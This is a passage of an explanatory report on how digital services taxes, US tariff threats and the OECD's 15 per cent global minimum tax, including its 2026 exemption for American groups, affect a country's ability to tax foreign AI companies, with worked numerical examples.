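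American officials expected roughly 30 groups to pay the French tax, most of them American, and argued that France had chosen the services and thresholds to spare its own companies. They pointed out that French politicians had called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. They also objected that it applied to revenue instead of profit and reached back to the start of 2019. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby for technology companies, makes a similar complaint about the British tax. City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax* quotes him on American concern about taxes that "single out multinationals headquartered there".

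Governments reply that the rules do not mention nationality. Poland's deputy digital minister told Money.pl (*Zwrot w sprawie podatku cyfrowego. Amerykanie schodzą z celownika*, 2026) that the planned Polish tax was not aimed at any one country and would also heavily affect Chinese platforms. A French company of Google's size and type would pay the French tax too.

That answers the charge of open discrimination, but a neutral rule can still fall almost entirely on foreigners, and a government can choose its thresholds for that reason. A tax on AI companies would be harder to defend on this point, because in a country with no AI companies of its own, every payer would be foreign and most would probably be American. H could answer that it already taxes the profit of local firms and has no other way to reach the profit of foreign AI companies. An income tax that covers both, with a presumed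 margin only for companies whose accounts officials cannot see, would fit that argument better than a separate levy.

### From truce to retreat

France and the United States avoided a tariff war in January 2020, when France postponed collection of its digital services tax until the end of the year. The Trump administration then opened cases on ten more jurisdictions, including the UK, India and the European Union. France resumed collection in December 2020, and the United States prepared tariffs on French goods but suspended them.

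The October 2021 agreement on the two pillars led to a wider truce. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK could keep their digital services taxes until Pillar One took effect, and the United States dropped its planned tariffs. Companies that paid more in the meantime than they would have owed under Pillar One could set the excess against later tax. Turkey and India soon joined on similar terms. The truce was due to end in December 2023, but the parties extended it to June 2024 and then let it lapse.

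India abolished a 2 per cent levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6 per cent advertising levy in April 2025, as it tried to secure a trade deal. The United States still raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent in August 2025, imposing half of that because of India's purchases of Russian oil.

Canada gave way under more direct pressure. Its 3 per cent tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June. Two days later Canada cancelled the tax, which its parliamentary budget office had expected to raise C$7.2bn over five years. Talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 per cent. Neither country's concession on digital taxes protected it from tariffs imposed for other reasons.

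### The 100 per cent threat

In April 2026 Trump threatened the UK with a "big tariff" over its digital services tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). On 26 June he widened the threat to every country that imposes such a tax on American companies. He promised an immediate 100 per cent tariff on "any and all Goods" from these countries and said it would override existing trade deals. The European Union had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

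Trump's wording left it unclear whether his tariff threat covered only new digital services taxes or also those already in force. He complained about European governments that were close to adopting one. By then, roughly half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax, according to Tax Foundation figures in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

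Trump may have had no quick legal way to carry out the threat. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under an emergency-powers law. He replaced them with a 10 per cent global tariff under a provision that allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 permits larger tariffs but requires an investigation, which took nearly five months in the French case. In November the trade office announced findings against 14 economies under Section 301, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes (USTR, 2026). Trump does not appear to have imposed the 100 per cent tariff on any country so far.

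The threat alone could still deter a country like H. Suppose H exports €1bn of goods a year to the United States, and its government loses 10 cents of tax for each euro of lost exports. Losing €120m of exports, or 12 per cent, would cancel out the €12m from the digital tax. A 100 per cent tariff would probably cut exports by much more. A country that mainly sells Americans services, such as call-centre work, would be less exposed, since the threat covers only goods.

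### What the threatened countries did

The British government had already faced consequences for keeping its tax. The United States paused a technology agreement with the UK within weeks of the November 2025 budget that confirmed the tax, according to City AM's *Digital Services Tax*. After the Trump administration called the tariff threat "not a bluff" in August 2026, British officials signalled that they might reconsider the tax, as Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Talks on the technology agreement had restarted, but the two sides were still deadlocked over the tax in late October, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*.

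Poland went ahead at first. On 31 July, five weeks after the threat, its digital ministry published a bill for a 3 per cent tax, which it expected to raise 31.7bn zloty (roughly €7.5bn) over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Wicepremier uderza w Karola Nawrockiego* reported that President Karol Nawrocki, who can veto legislation, opposed the bill. By mid-August the government was still studying the bill's likely effect on relations with the United States, and Telepolis.pl's *Google i Facebook nadal będą drwić z Polski?* suggested that ministers might shelve it.

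The older European taxes have survived in Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria. Austria's rate, 5 per cent on online advertising, is the highest of the five. The campaigners who wrote to Burnham said that Italy and Malaysia had widened their taxes or raised the rate, and that France was considering doing so. The governments that withdrew their taxes, Canada, India and Pakistan, were all seeking trade deals with the United States at the time. But Britain was too, so wanting a deal does not fully explain which governments gave way.

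On 27 November the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, backed an EU-wide digital tax after EU leaders had discussed the union's next long-term budget without reaching agreement, according to Money.pl's *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów. Wskazuje na jedną przeszkodę* (2026). The US State Department had already rejected any such tax, and Ireland also opposed it, according to Kitson's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (2026). EU tax measures normally need the consent of all 27 governments, so Ireland could block the plan on its own.

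## The 15 per cent minimum tax and who collects it

Ireland opposes an EU digital tax, but it already receives money from the other half of the 2021 agreement, the 15 per cent minimum tax known as Pillar Two. *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that multinationals paid the Irish government about €1bn extra in July 2026 as the new rate took effect. The minimum tax needs no new treaty, and governments have introduced it by changing their own laws. But it gives the countries where a company's customers are no new right to tax its profit, so most of the money goes to countries where multinationals already book profit or have their headquarters.

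### How the top-up works

The tax applies to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750m in two of the previous four years. About 30 per cent of multinationals are that large, but they earn about 90 per cent of multinational profit. The minimum tax would cover an AI company with revenue of €15bn, which is too small for Amount A.

For each country, the group adds up the profit of all its companies there and the tax they pay on it. The profit figure comes from the financial accounts, with some adjustments, because governments define taxable profit in different ways. Tax divided by profit gives the effective rate. If that rate is below 15 per cent, the gap is the top-up percentage. The group also subtracts a deduction based on its local payroll and tangible assets, such as buildings and machines:

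top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (local profit − deduction)

The example company pays €150m of tax on its €3bn of profit in Country L, an effective rate of 5 per cent. Without the deduction, it owes a top-up of 10 per cent of €3bn, or €300m. It owes no top-up in the United States, where it pays 21 per cent. The top-up raises its total tax from €2,040m to €2,340m and its average rate from 17 to 19.5 per cent.

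Losses in one country do not reduce the top-up in another. If the no-profit version of the company booked a €3bn profit in L and a €3bn loss in the United States, it would still owe the €300m. The minimum tax can therefore apply to an AI company that makes no money overall, provided it has already moved valuable rights to a low-tax country.

The deduction lowers the top-up tax for groups with real operations in a low-tax country. It began at 10 per cent of payroll and 8 per cent of the value of tangible assets, and it falls in steps to 5 per cent of each by 2033. The example company has so few staff and assets in L that the deduction would make little difference. If the company built data centres in L, with €10bn of buildings and servers, a 5 per cent deduction would exempt €500m of profit and cut the top-up to €250m.

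Because of the deduction, the tax falls mainly on profit from intangible assets such as patents and software, as Michel (2026) points out in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*. Michel directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and opposes the tax. This feature helps a country that wants to tax AI profits, since the rights to a model are intangible.

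The deduction is less helpful to a country that relies mainly on labour-intensive industry. Suppose a large foreign outsourcing group employs the 20,000 workers in Country H, pays them €120m a year and earns €10m there, untaxed because H has granted it a tax holiday. If H introduced its own top-up tax, it would collect nothing in 2026, because the payroll deduction for that year is 9.4 per cent of pay, or €11.3m, which is more than the profit. At the final rate of 5 per cent, H would collect €600,000 a year if the group still employed those workers.

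### The order of collection

Country L has the first claim on the €300m, which it can collect through a domestic top-up tax (QDMTT). If L has no such tax, the country of the group's parent company can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If neither country collects it, other countries where the group operates can do so under the undertaxed profits rule.

Countries that apply the backstop divide the money according to the group's employees and tangible assets in each of them. Canada's bill to introduce the rule gives the two measures equal weight, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Insights* (2026). Suppose the example company operates in two countries with the rule, Germany and France, and has 3,000 employees in Germany, 1,000 in France and €400m of tangible assets in each. Germany has 75 per cent of the employees and 50 per cent of the assets, so it collects the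 average, 62.5 per cent, which is €187.5m. France collects the remaining €112.5m.

| Rules in force | Country L | Parent's country | Germany | France | Country H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L has a domestic top-up tax | €300m | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| L has none, but the parent's country has an income inclusion rule | €0 | €300m | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Neither has a rule, but Germany and France apply the backstop | €0 | €0 | €187.5m | €112.5m | €0 |
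| No country has a rule | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

H's column would stay the same even if H adopted all three rules, because the company has no parent, profit, staff or assets there. If the company opened a sales office in H with 40 people in rented rooms, and both L and the parent's country declined to collect, H's share would be about half of 1 per cent, or €1.5m. A higher minimum rate would increase the €300m without changing who receives it. Pillar Two's subject-to-tax rule is meant for developing countries, but it covers only payments between companies in the same group, and H's customers are outside the group.

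The order of collection gives low-tax countries a strong reason to join. If L refuses to collect the €300m and another government takes it, the company pays the same amount and L loses the revenue. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* attributes the rapid spread of domestic top-up taxes to this reasoning. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) supports it with data on 104 countries and the ten countries that invest most in each. When the share of those investors with an income inclusion rule was 10 percentage points higher, a country was 7.7 points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. This correlation fits the theory, but it could also arise because countries that follow OECD standards receive most of their investment from one another.

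The threat works only if another government would collect the tax. At present none would collect it from the example company, because the US exemption of January 2026 frees American groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. L can still take the €300m, but it could now leave the money with the company instead.

### Who is receiving the money

Ireland has kept its 12.5 per cent tax rate on ordinary trading profit and added a domestic top-up for large groups. The government now forecasts a gain of €5bn for 2027, whereas its finance department used to expect a loss from the OECD's reforms. The Fiscal Council (2025), Ireland's budget watchdog, noted that the department had changed its forecast for 2026 from a loss of €2bn to a gain of €3bn.

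Ireland's corporate tax receipts reached a record €10.8bn in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). The top-up accounts for only some of the increase, because strong earnings at technology companies also contributed. Ireland does not intend to share any of this money. In September the finance minister, Simon Harris, rejected the idea of sharing tax from Irish-based technology companies with other EU states, after comments by his French counterpart. He argued that Ireland alone decides its tax policy and that the EU cannot change this, according to The Irish Times' *Tax take from Irish-based tech companies will not be shared* (2026).

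Guernsey, a Channel Island with about 65,000 people, taxes most company profit at zero. Its government raised its forecast for annual Pillar Two revenue from £10m to at least £30m, according to Guernsey Press' *Extra tax millions a big factor in Ozouets proposal* (2024). Guernsey Press' *States ‘more than £100m. in the black for 2025’* (2026) reported that the 2025 accounts include an estimated £39m. That is about £600 for each resident and more than a third of the island's surplus that year. Companies will not pay any of it until 2027, according to Bailiwick Express, so the sum is still a forecast. The Isle of Man expects £35m a year from 2027, according to Manx Radio's *Treasury Minister says income will be a welcome contribution*.

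Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). States of Jersey (2025) warned that the revenue was hard to forecast because it depends on how the rules work in practice. Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one at 15 per cent. The tax applies only to groups above the €750m threshold, so it closely resembles a domestic top-up tax.

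These islands had feared that large groups would leave. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. John Vella of Oxford University's Centre for Business Taxation cautioned in the same report that companies would want to wait and see how the rules settled.

Andrew Leahey, a tax scholar at Drexel University, defends the windfalls. In a column also excerpted by Speck, he argued that the deal should be judged by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and whether they gain less from shifting profit. The deal passes both tests in the example. The company pays €300m more, and moving a euro of profit from the United States to L now saves it 6 cents instead of 16. But a country with displaced workers wants a share of the money, so it matters to that country that the €300m goes to L,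 where the company employs almost nobody.

The change in who collects also affected richer countries. In *Revenue effects of the global minimum tax* (2021), the EU Tax Observatory estimated that the EU would gain more than €80bn a year, and expected rich countries to benefit most because most multinationals have their headquarters there. *The impact of the global minimum tax on corporate tax revenues* (Brun, Pycroft and colleagues, 2025), by European Commission researchers, put the gain at €25.7bn a year. The two models differ in many ways, but the spread of domestic top-up taxes is probably part of the reason for the lower estimate, because a low-tax country that collects first leaves nothing for the parent company's country to collect.

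### How much the tax raises worldwide

The OECD has revised its estimate several times:

| Published | Basis | Extra revenue a year | Share of world corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Model | $150bn | – |
| January 2023 | Model with newer data | $220bn | 9% |
| January 2024 | Model | $155bn–192bn | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026 | Model that allows for the US exemption | $91bn–155bn | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026 | Company accounts for 2024 | $90bn–124bn | 2.4–3.4% |

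The 2023 figure was higher than the first because the biggest companies' low-taxed profits had grown, according to Business Standard. OECD (2024) attributed a third of the expected gain to groups shifting less profit, and the rest to the top-up taxes themselves. The model published in July 2026 compares the current rules with a world without any minimum tax. OECD (2026) expects the rules to reduce profit-shifting by between 22.6 and 44.6 per cent, but says the effects may take time to appear. The model also allows for new concessions on tax incentives and shows gains for every group of countries, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

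The estimate for 2024 is the only one that uses companies' actual behaviour under the tax. The OECD's *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compared groups just above the €750m threshold with groups just below it, before and after the rules began. Both faced the same economy, so any difference that emerged in 2024 was probably due to the tax. Effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points more for the groups above the threshold than for those below it. From this, the paper estimated that governments collected an extra €79bn to €109bn, as Thomas reported for Reuters.

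The comparison is good for detecting whether the tax had an effect, but less reliable for estimating its total revenue. Most of the money should come from the largest multinationals, and a group with revenue of €80bn may respond quite differently from one with €800m. In 2024 the rules were also in force in fewer countries than they are now, and American groups were not yet exempt from any of them. The true figure for 2026 could therefore be higher or lower.

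Michel puts the revenue at about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. That is right as a share of corporate tax receipts, but in dollars it is about half, because those receipts have grown. He blames the shortfall on old data that overstated profit-shifting, the assumption that nearly every country would join, and exemptions that any compromise was bound to include.

He also doubts the finding that the tax has not reduced investment or employment. Applying other economists' estimates to a 1.7-point rise in the effective rate, he calculates that investment would eventually fall by about 8 per cent. One year is too short to rule that out, since companies plan factories and data centres years ahead. His argument that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global agreement is harder to accept. Governments had long been reluctant to do so alone because they feared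 putting their own companies at a disadvantage, and Koch and colleagues' results suggest that countries respond to one another's choices.

### Tax credits and subsidies

A government can still return much of the tax if it chooses the right method. Suppose L raises its tax rate to 15 per cent, so that the example company pays €450m, and then wants to give €300m back. If L cuts the company's tax bill by that amount, the effective rate falls to 5 per cent and the company owes the €300m again as a top-up. L can instead give a refundable credit, which it pays in cash if the company does not owe enough tax to use it. The rules treat this credit as income to the company instead of a reduction in tax.

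| How L returns €300m | Profit counted | Tax counted | Top-up | Company's net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It returns nothing | €3,000m | €450m | €0 | €450m |
| Lower tax bill | €3,000m | €150m | €300m | €450m |
| Refundable credit | €3,300m | €450m | €45m | €195m |

With the credit, the effective rate is 13.6 per cent on paper, but the company pays only 6.5 per cent of its original €3bn. Credits that a company can sell to others get similar treatment. Barbados, Belgium, Hungary, Ireland and Singapore are among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify, according to Koch and colleagues. Bermuda passed a law on credits the year its 15 per cent tax began. One of these credits, aimed mainly at multinational insurers, depends on local jobs and spending. The January 2026 agreement added further protection for incentives tied to real activity.

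The usual defence of such credits is that governments give them for spending on wages, research or equipment, whereas a low tax rate also rewards a group for moving profit on paper. This holds for the example company, which spends so little in L that it could hardly qualify for a €300m credit that depended on spending there. The weakness matters more for a country that offers credits to a group with large laboratories or data centres.

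Governments can also compete outside corporate tax, with grants, lower value-added tax or lower income tax for skilled staff. Singapore has promised to keep using incentives to attract investment. Poorer countries are at a disadvantage. Many have relied on tax holidays, which require no cash up front but push the effective rate below 15 per cent and so trigger a top-up tax. For this reason, Vietnam has been looking for alternatives. Refundable credits need money that a poor country's treasury may not have.

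Supporters can point out that competition over tax rates has eased. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7 per cent in 2015 to 23.3 per cent in 2021, the year of the agreement, then rose to 24.2 per cent by 2025. Among the 33 countries and territories that had rates below 15 per cent in 2021, the average rose from 5.9 to 7.5 per cent. Koch and colleagues warn that governments also needed money after the pandemic, so the agreement may not explain all of the change. They conclude that the minimum tax has altered tax competition without ending it.

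### Disputes and the work for tax offices

Unlike Amount A, the minimum tax has no treaty of its own and no panels to settle disputes. Each country writes the rules into its own law from a common model, which two governments may read differently. If both tax the same profit, the company must go to national courts or ask the two governments to negotiate under an ordinary tax treaty, if they have one. According to Alvarez & Marsal, such negotiations took 27.4 months on average in 2024. They are also designed for two countries, while a dispute over the backstop could involve a dozen.

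Cyprus's income inclusion rule is an early example of disagreement over which national rules are valid. The OECD keeps a record of rules that meet its standard, and other countries rely on it when deciding whether a top-up has already been collected properly. Cyprus's rule was not on the record, but in May 2026 the European Commission told EU members to treat it as valid, according to EY (2026). Countries outside the EU have no obligation to do the same.

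Because the minimum tax does not rely on a treaty, it did not need approval from the US Senate, and a country could start as soon as its own parliament agreed. That advantage matters for any future rule on AI. To limit disagreement without a treaty, the OECD publishes detailed guidance, which it consolidated again in May 2026.

A group must calculate its effective rate in every country where it operates and report the results in a standard information return. *OECD Pillar Two Compliance Costs* (Bray, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of finance and tax managers to estimate the cost to groups based in the EU at about €1.2bn to set up and €517m a year after that. Nobody has published a comparable figure for tax offices, which have to check the returns.

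In principle, a group can file one return in one country, and that country's tax office sends it to the others. This works only between governments that have agreed to exchange returns. By the end of May 2026, 36 had signed the agreement, far fewer than apply the tax. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) shows some of the remaining gaps. Switzerland lists 28 partners, but two of them, Slovakia and the Isle of Man, receive returns without sending any. Malaysia expects its filing system to open in early 2027. Nigeria's new regulations set the threshold at €750m, while the act they implement sets it at £750m.

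Australia, France and the UK responded by agreeing either not to demand a local copy or to waive penalties if a group files on time in another participating country. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, as saying that the January 2026 package "enhances tax certainty, reduces complexity, and protects tax bases". EY found that businesses saw the package as only a modest simplification. The OECD is also testing a way for tax offices to identify low-risk groups from their returns and leave them out of audits. That would help small administrations most, though a country like H would still have to consider whether to run the system at all for the few groups that book low-taxed profit there.

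### The timetable and the countries outside

Under the October 2021 agreement, the minimum tax was to start in 2023, but technical problems and slow politics delayed it by a year. In December 2022 the EU adopted a directive requiring its members to apply the rules, and the first countries began in 2024. The backstop followed in 2025. The first information returns, covering 2024, were generally due by 30 June 2026, although Portugal extended its deadline to the end of September. Ireland therefore received its first substantial payments almost five years after the agreement.

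Koch and colleagues counted 63 countries and territories with at least one of the three rules in 2026, out of 218 for which they had information. Of the 63, 33 had all three. The total in December is probably about the same. Saudi Arabia will join the list in January 2027. Kenya published detailed regulations in September and asked groups to register with its tax authority by the end of November.

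Adoption is highest in Europe, where 35 of 50 countries and territories have a domestic top-up tax, compared with 13 of 48 in Asia. Fewer places have adopted the backstop, and 26 of the 33 that have are in Europe. Several EU members with few parent companies, including Estonia and Malta, have used an option to postpone the rules. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands have neither a corporate tax nor a top-up tax, so profit that a group books there goes untaxed unless another country taxes it.

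China, India and the United States apply none of the three rules. Chinese and Indian groups can still owe top-ups abroad, but the sums seem small so far. For 2024, the carmaker BYD set aside 9.4m yuan (about €1.2m), roughly 0.02 per cent of its profit. Tencent and Alibaba, which both develop AI models, told investors they expected no material effect.

The absence of the United States matters more because many of the largest multinationals are based there. President Trump withdrew American support for the agreement in January 2025, and other governments then had to decide whether to apply the income inclusion rule and the backstop to American companies.

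## The exemption for American companies

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order stating that the 2021 agreement had "no force or effect in the United States". The Biden administration had helped to negotiate the minimum tax, but Congress had never adopted it. Despite the order, other governments could still apply the tax to American companies.

The main American objection, according to Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), was that the undertaxed profits rule let countries tax profit earned outside their borders. It could apply even to profit that an American company earned at home. If research credits cut the example company's effective rate in the United States to 13 per cent, the top-up on its €9bn of American profit would be 2 per cent, ignoring the deduction for staff and assets, and Germany and France could collect that €180m.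 A temporary exemption protected these profits, but only for years beginning before the end of 2025.

### The "revenge tax" and the G7 deal

Republicans in Congress pressed other governments with Section 899, a clause in the draft of the 2025 tax and spending law. Critics called the clause the "revenge tax". It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule. In the House version, the rate would have risen by 5 percentage points a year. A German fund that received $100m in American dividends and normally paid $15m in tax on them would have paid $20m in the first year and $25m in the second.

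On 28 June 2025, six days before the bill became law, the G7 announced that American groups would be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Congress dropped Section 899. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification was that American law already taxed companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

The other six G7 governments may have granted the exemption to avoid retaliatory taxes that would have been dropped anyway. TaxWatch's *A Blank Cheque?* (2025) points out that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly opposed the taxes, and that American financial firms were lobbying against them because they feared losing foreign investment. TaxWatch, a British research group critical of corporate tax avoidance, adds that the United States kept other ways to retaliate, including the Section 301 tariffs it has threatened over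 digital taxes. But the six governments had to decide while the retaliatory taxes were still in the bill.

They made the announcement without the rest of the Inclusive Framework, and China, India and Brazil reportedly opposed rewriting the rules for American companies. Yet on 5 January 2026 all 147 members accepted a package that rewrote them. This took only six months because the OECD could change the rules by issuing new guidance, since the minimum tax, unlike Amount A, does not rest on a treaty.

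European governments could have refused the exemption by citing the EU's unanimity rule on tax. But the EU's minimum tax directive already accepts any "safe harbour" agreed through the OECD, meaning a rule that treats the top-up as zero for groups that meet certain conditions. The Commission could therefore argue that the directive didn't need amending and governments didn't need to vote again. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, thinks governments accepted the exemption mainly because they feared retaliation.

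### What the package changed

For years beginning in 2026 or later, a group whose parent company is in a qualifying country can choose to have its top-up tax set to zero under the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The choice covers all its subsidiaries and its share of joint ventures, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). The exemption depends only on where the group's ultimate parent is, so it covers the French subsidiary of an American group but not the American subsidiary of a German group.

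If Country L has no domestic top-up tax, no other country can now collect the €300m from the example company under the minimum tax rules. Germany and France lose their shares under the backstop, and Country H would lose the €1.5m it might have collected if the company had a small office there.

Countries where American groups have regional holding companies also lose potential tax revenue. If a parent's own government did not apply the income inclusion rule, the original rules let the next country down the chain of ownership do so. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that many American multinationals hold subsidiaries through British companies, so the UK could have collected top-up tax on those subsidiaries' low-taxed profits.

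The package does not change domestic top-up taxes, and L calculates its €300m without counting any American tax on the same profit. But L must treat all large groups alike, because other countries would stop recognising its tax if it charged the top-up to French groups and not to American ones. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* lists guidance from September 2026 under which a tax does not count towards the 15 per cent if it is explicitly conditional, for example if a group owes it only when another country would otherwise collect a top-up.

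American groups must still file returns and pay any top-up tax for 2024 and 2025. To exempt them for 2026, governments have to change their laws retrospectively. The UK published a draft in July that would apply from 1 January 2026, according to OECD Pillars, and Australia plans the same starting date. Rebecca Burch, the US Treasury official responsible for international tax, told a conference in June that she did not "anticipate problems" with other countries' laws, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Sees No Obstacles to Implementing Global-Tax Exemption Pact* (2026).

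A country whose constitution forbids retrospective changes must adopt the exemption as soon as it can. Until then, it may collect its usual share but no more. If France were in this position and Germany were not, France would still collect its €112.5m from the example company, and nobody would collect Germany's €187.5m.

### Which countries qualify

The exemption is open in principle to any country whose tax system meets seven conditions.

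| Part of the tax system | What the country must have |
|---|---|
| Tax on domestic profit | A corporate tax rate of at least 20%, including regional taxes |
| | A minimum tax of at least 15%, either a domestic top-up tax or one on profit in the financial accounts |
| | No material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15% on their domestic profits overall |
| Tax on foreign profit | A broad tax on the profits of foreign subsidiaries, even if the money stays abroad |
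| | Substantial rules against profit-shifting |
| | No material risk that its multinationals pay less than 15% on their foreign profits taken together |
| Both | A tax credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes |

The sixth condition departs furthest from the original minimum tax, which requires 15 per cent in each country separately. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026), a brief for the FACT Coalition, argues that negotiators designed the conditions to match existing American law. The coalition is an American alliance that campaigns against tax havens. The United States is the only country on the OECD's list, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028. A country that met only the domestic conditions by 1 January 2026 can get a smaller exemption, which protects its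 companies' home profits from the undertaxed profits rule.

The United States could lose its status if Congress cut the corporate rate below 20 per cent or weakened the taxes the exemption depends on. One of these is the corporate alternative minimum tax, a 15 per cent charge on the profit that very large companies report to investors. Milin and Georges doubt that the American system meets the 15 per cent test even now, given the tax breaks Congress passed in 2025, and they accuse the Treasury of weakening the alternative minimum tax through regulation.

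These conditions are in some tension with the Treasury's claim to have protected American sovereignty. *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (Bloomberg, 2026) argued that they tie future Congresses to a narrow range of tax policies. The constraint may be weak, though. A country has to report important changes within three months, but the package sets no automatic penalty. The Inclusive Framework would only "consider the best path forward", and since it works by consensus, the United States would have a say in any ruling on itself.

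### Averaging across countries

The United States taxes its companies' low-taxed foreign profits under a law Congress passed in 2017. The tax was called GILTI and is now called NCTI. From 2026 it is 12.6 per cent of a group's foreign profit, minus 90 per cent of the tax the group has paid abroad. A group therefore owes nothing to the United States under this tax once its foreign taxes average 14 per cent.

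If the example company's only foreign profit is the €3bn in L, the charge starts at €378m. The company subtracts €135m, 90 per cent of the €150m it paid to L, and owes the United States €243m. Earlier calculations left this tax out, but the original minimum tax rules counted it towards the 15 per cent, so Germany and France would have shared only the remaining €57m.

The result changes if the company also books €3bn of profit in a country that taxes it at 25 per cent. The company then pays €900m in foreign taxes on €6bn of profit, an average of 15 per cent. The United States collects nothing, even though L's profit is still taxed at only 5 per cent.

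| Situation | L collects | United States collects on L's profit | Other countries could collect before the exemption | Other countries can collect now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L has a domestic top-up tax | €450m | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| L has none, and the group has no other foreign profit | €150m | €243m | €57m | €0 |
| L has none, and the group also has €3bn taxed at 25% | €150m | €0 | €300m | €0 |

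The table also shows when L has reason to keep a domestic top-up tax. In the second situation, introducing one would bring L €300m and cost the company only €57m, because the American government would lose the rest in tax receipts. In the third, the company would bear the whole €300m, so it would have a much stronger motive to move its profit to a country without the tax.

A loss-making AI company gains more from the American method. In the no-profit version of the example, the company has a €3bn profit in L and a €3bn loss in the United States. The American calculation subtracts the loss from the foreign profit, so the company owes no American tax on that profit, though it uses up a loss that it could have deducted later. Under the original rules, other countries could have collected €300m, but now only L can.

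The American tax can also be stricter than the minimum tax. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, points out that the American tax no longer has a deduction for tangible assets and does not let companies carry foreign losses forward. If the example company had €10bn of data centres in L and no other foreign profit, the minimum tax would exempt profit equal to 7.4 per cent of their value in 2026, and the top-up would be €226m. The American charge would still be €243m. An American AI group with large data centres abroad might therefore pay more under American rules, provided it had no high-taxed foreign profit to raise its average foreign tax rate.

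### How much revenue other countries lose

TaxWatch has made the main worldwide estimate. It used OECD data on American groups' profits and taxes in about 108 countries to calculate the extra tax needed to raise their rate to 15 per cent in each country that supports the minimum tax. The total for 2021 was $60bn. Excluding countries likely to have domestic top-up taxes reduced it to about $27bn. TaxWatch then assumed that this amount would grow in line with American profits, reaching $40.5bn a year by 2026.

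That figure is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out the American tax on foreign profit and the deductions for payroll and assets. Leaving out the American tax would turn the €57m in the second row of the table into €300m. TaxWatch acknowledges both omissions and says governments hold better data that they will not publish. The British Treasury refused to release its own estimate, saying that officials needed a "safe space" to develop policy.

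In March 2026, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, estimated that the exemption would cost the UK £700m a year, according to International Tax Review's *US pillar two side-by-side deal will cost UK £700m per year* (2026). That is nearly a third of the £2.2bn a year the government had expected from the whole minimum tax. Australia expects to lose much less, A$240m over five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Australia Projects $173 Million Hit From US Global Tax Carve-out* (2026). The UK's popularity as a base for American holding companies probably explains some of the difference.

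Campaigners often cite a larger number for Europe. Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland's GDP to Trump's tax conquest* refers to €14bn a year, which is the group's estimate of all the tax the EU loses to profit-shifting by American multinationals, not the cost of the exemption.

At the other extreme, the Bloomberg column *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argued that a full minimum tax would have raised little, because American companies typically pay more than 15 per cent already. That is hard to reconcile with the British forecast. A company can also pay more than 15 per cent on average but less than that on its profits in a particular low-tax country, as the third row of the table shows.

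### Whether the deal saved the minimum tax

In the US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, Bessent called the package a "historic victory" that left American companies subject only to American minimum taxes. This overstated the result, since American groups still owe other countries' domestic top-up taxes. The OECD (2026) stressed those taxes when it defended the deal, presenting them as the main protection for countries' tax bases, particularly in developing countries.

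Companies liked the package partly for other reasons. Business at OECD, which represents employers at the organisation, welcomed its simpler calculations and its protection for tax incentives. A group can now count certain credits for spending or production as tax paid, up to 5.5 per cent of its local payroll or depreciation, whichever is greater. If a German group spends €1bn a year on staff at an American laboratory, it can count up to €55m of American research credits as tax paid. Previously, Germany would have treated those credits as a reduction in tax and might have charged a top-up tax.

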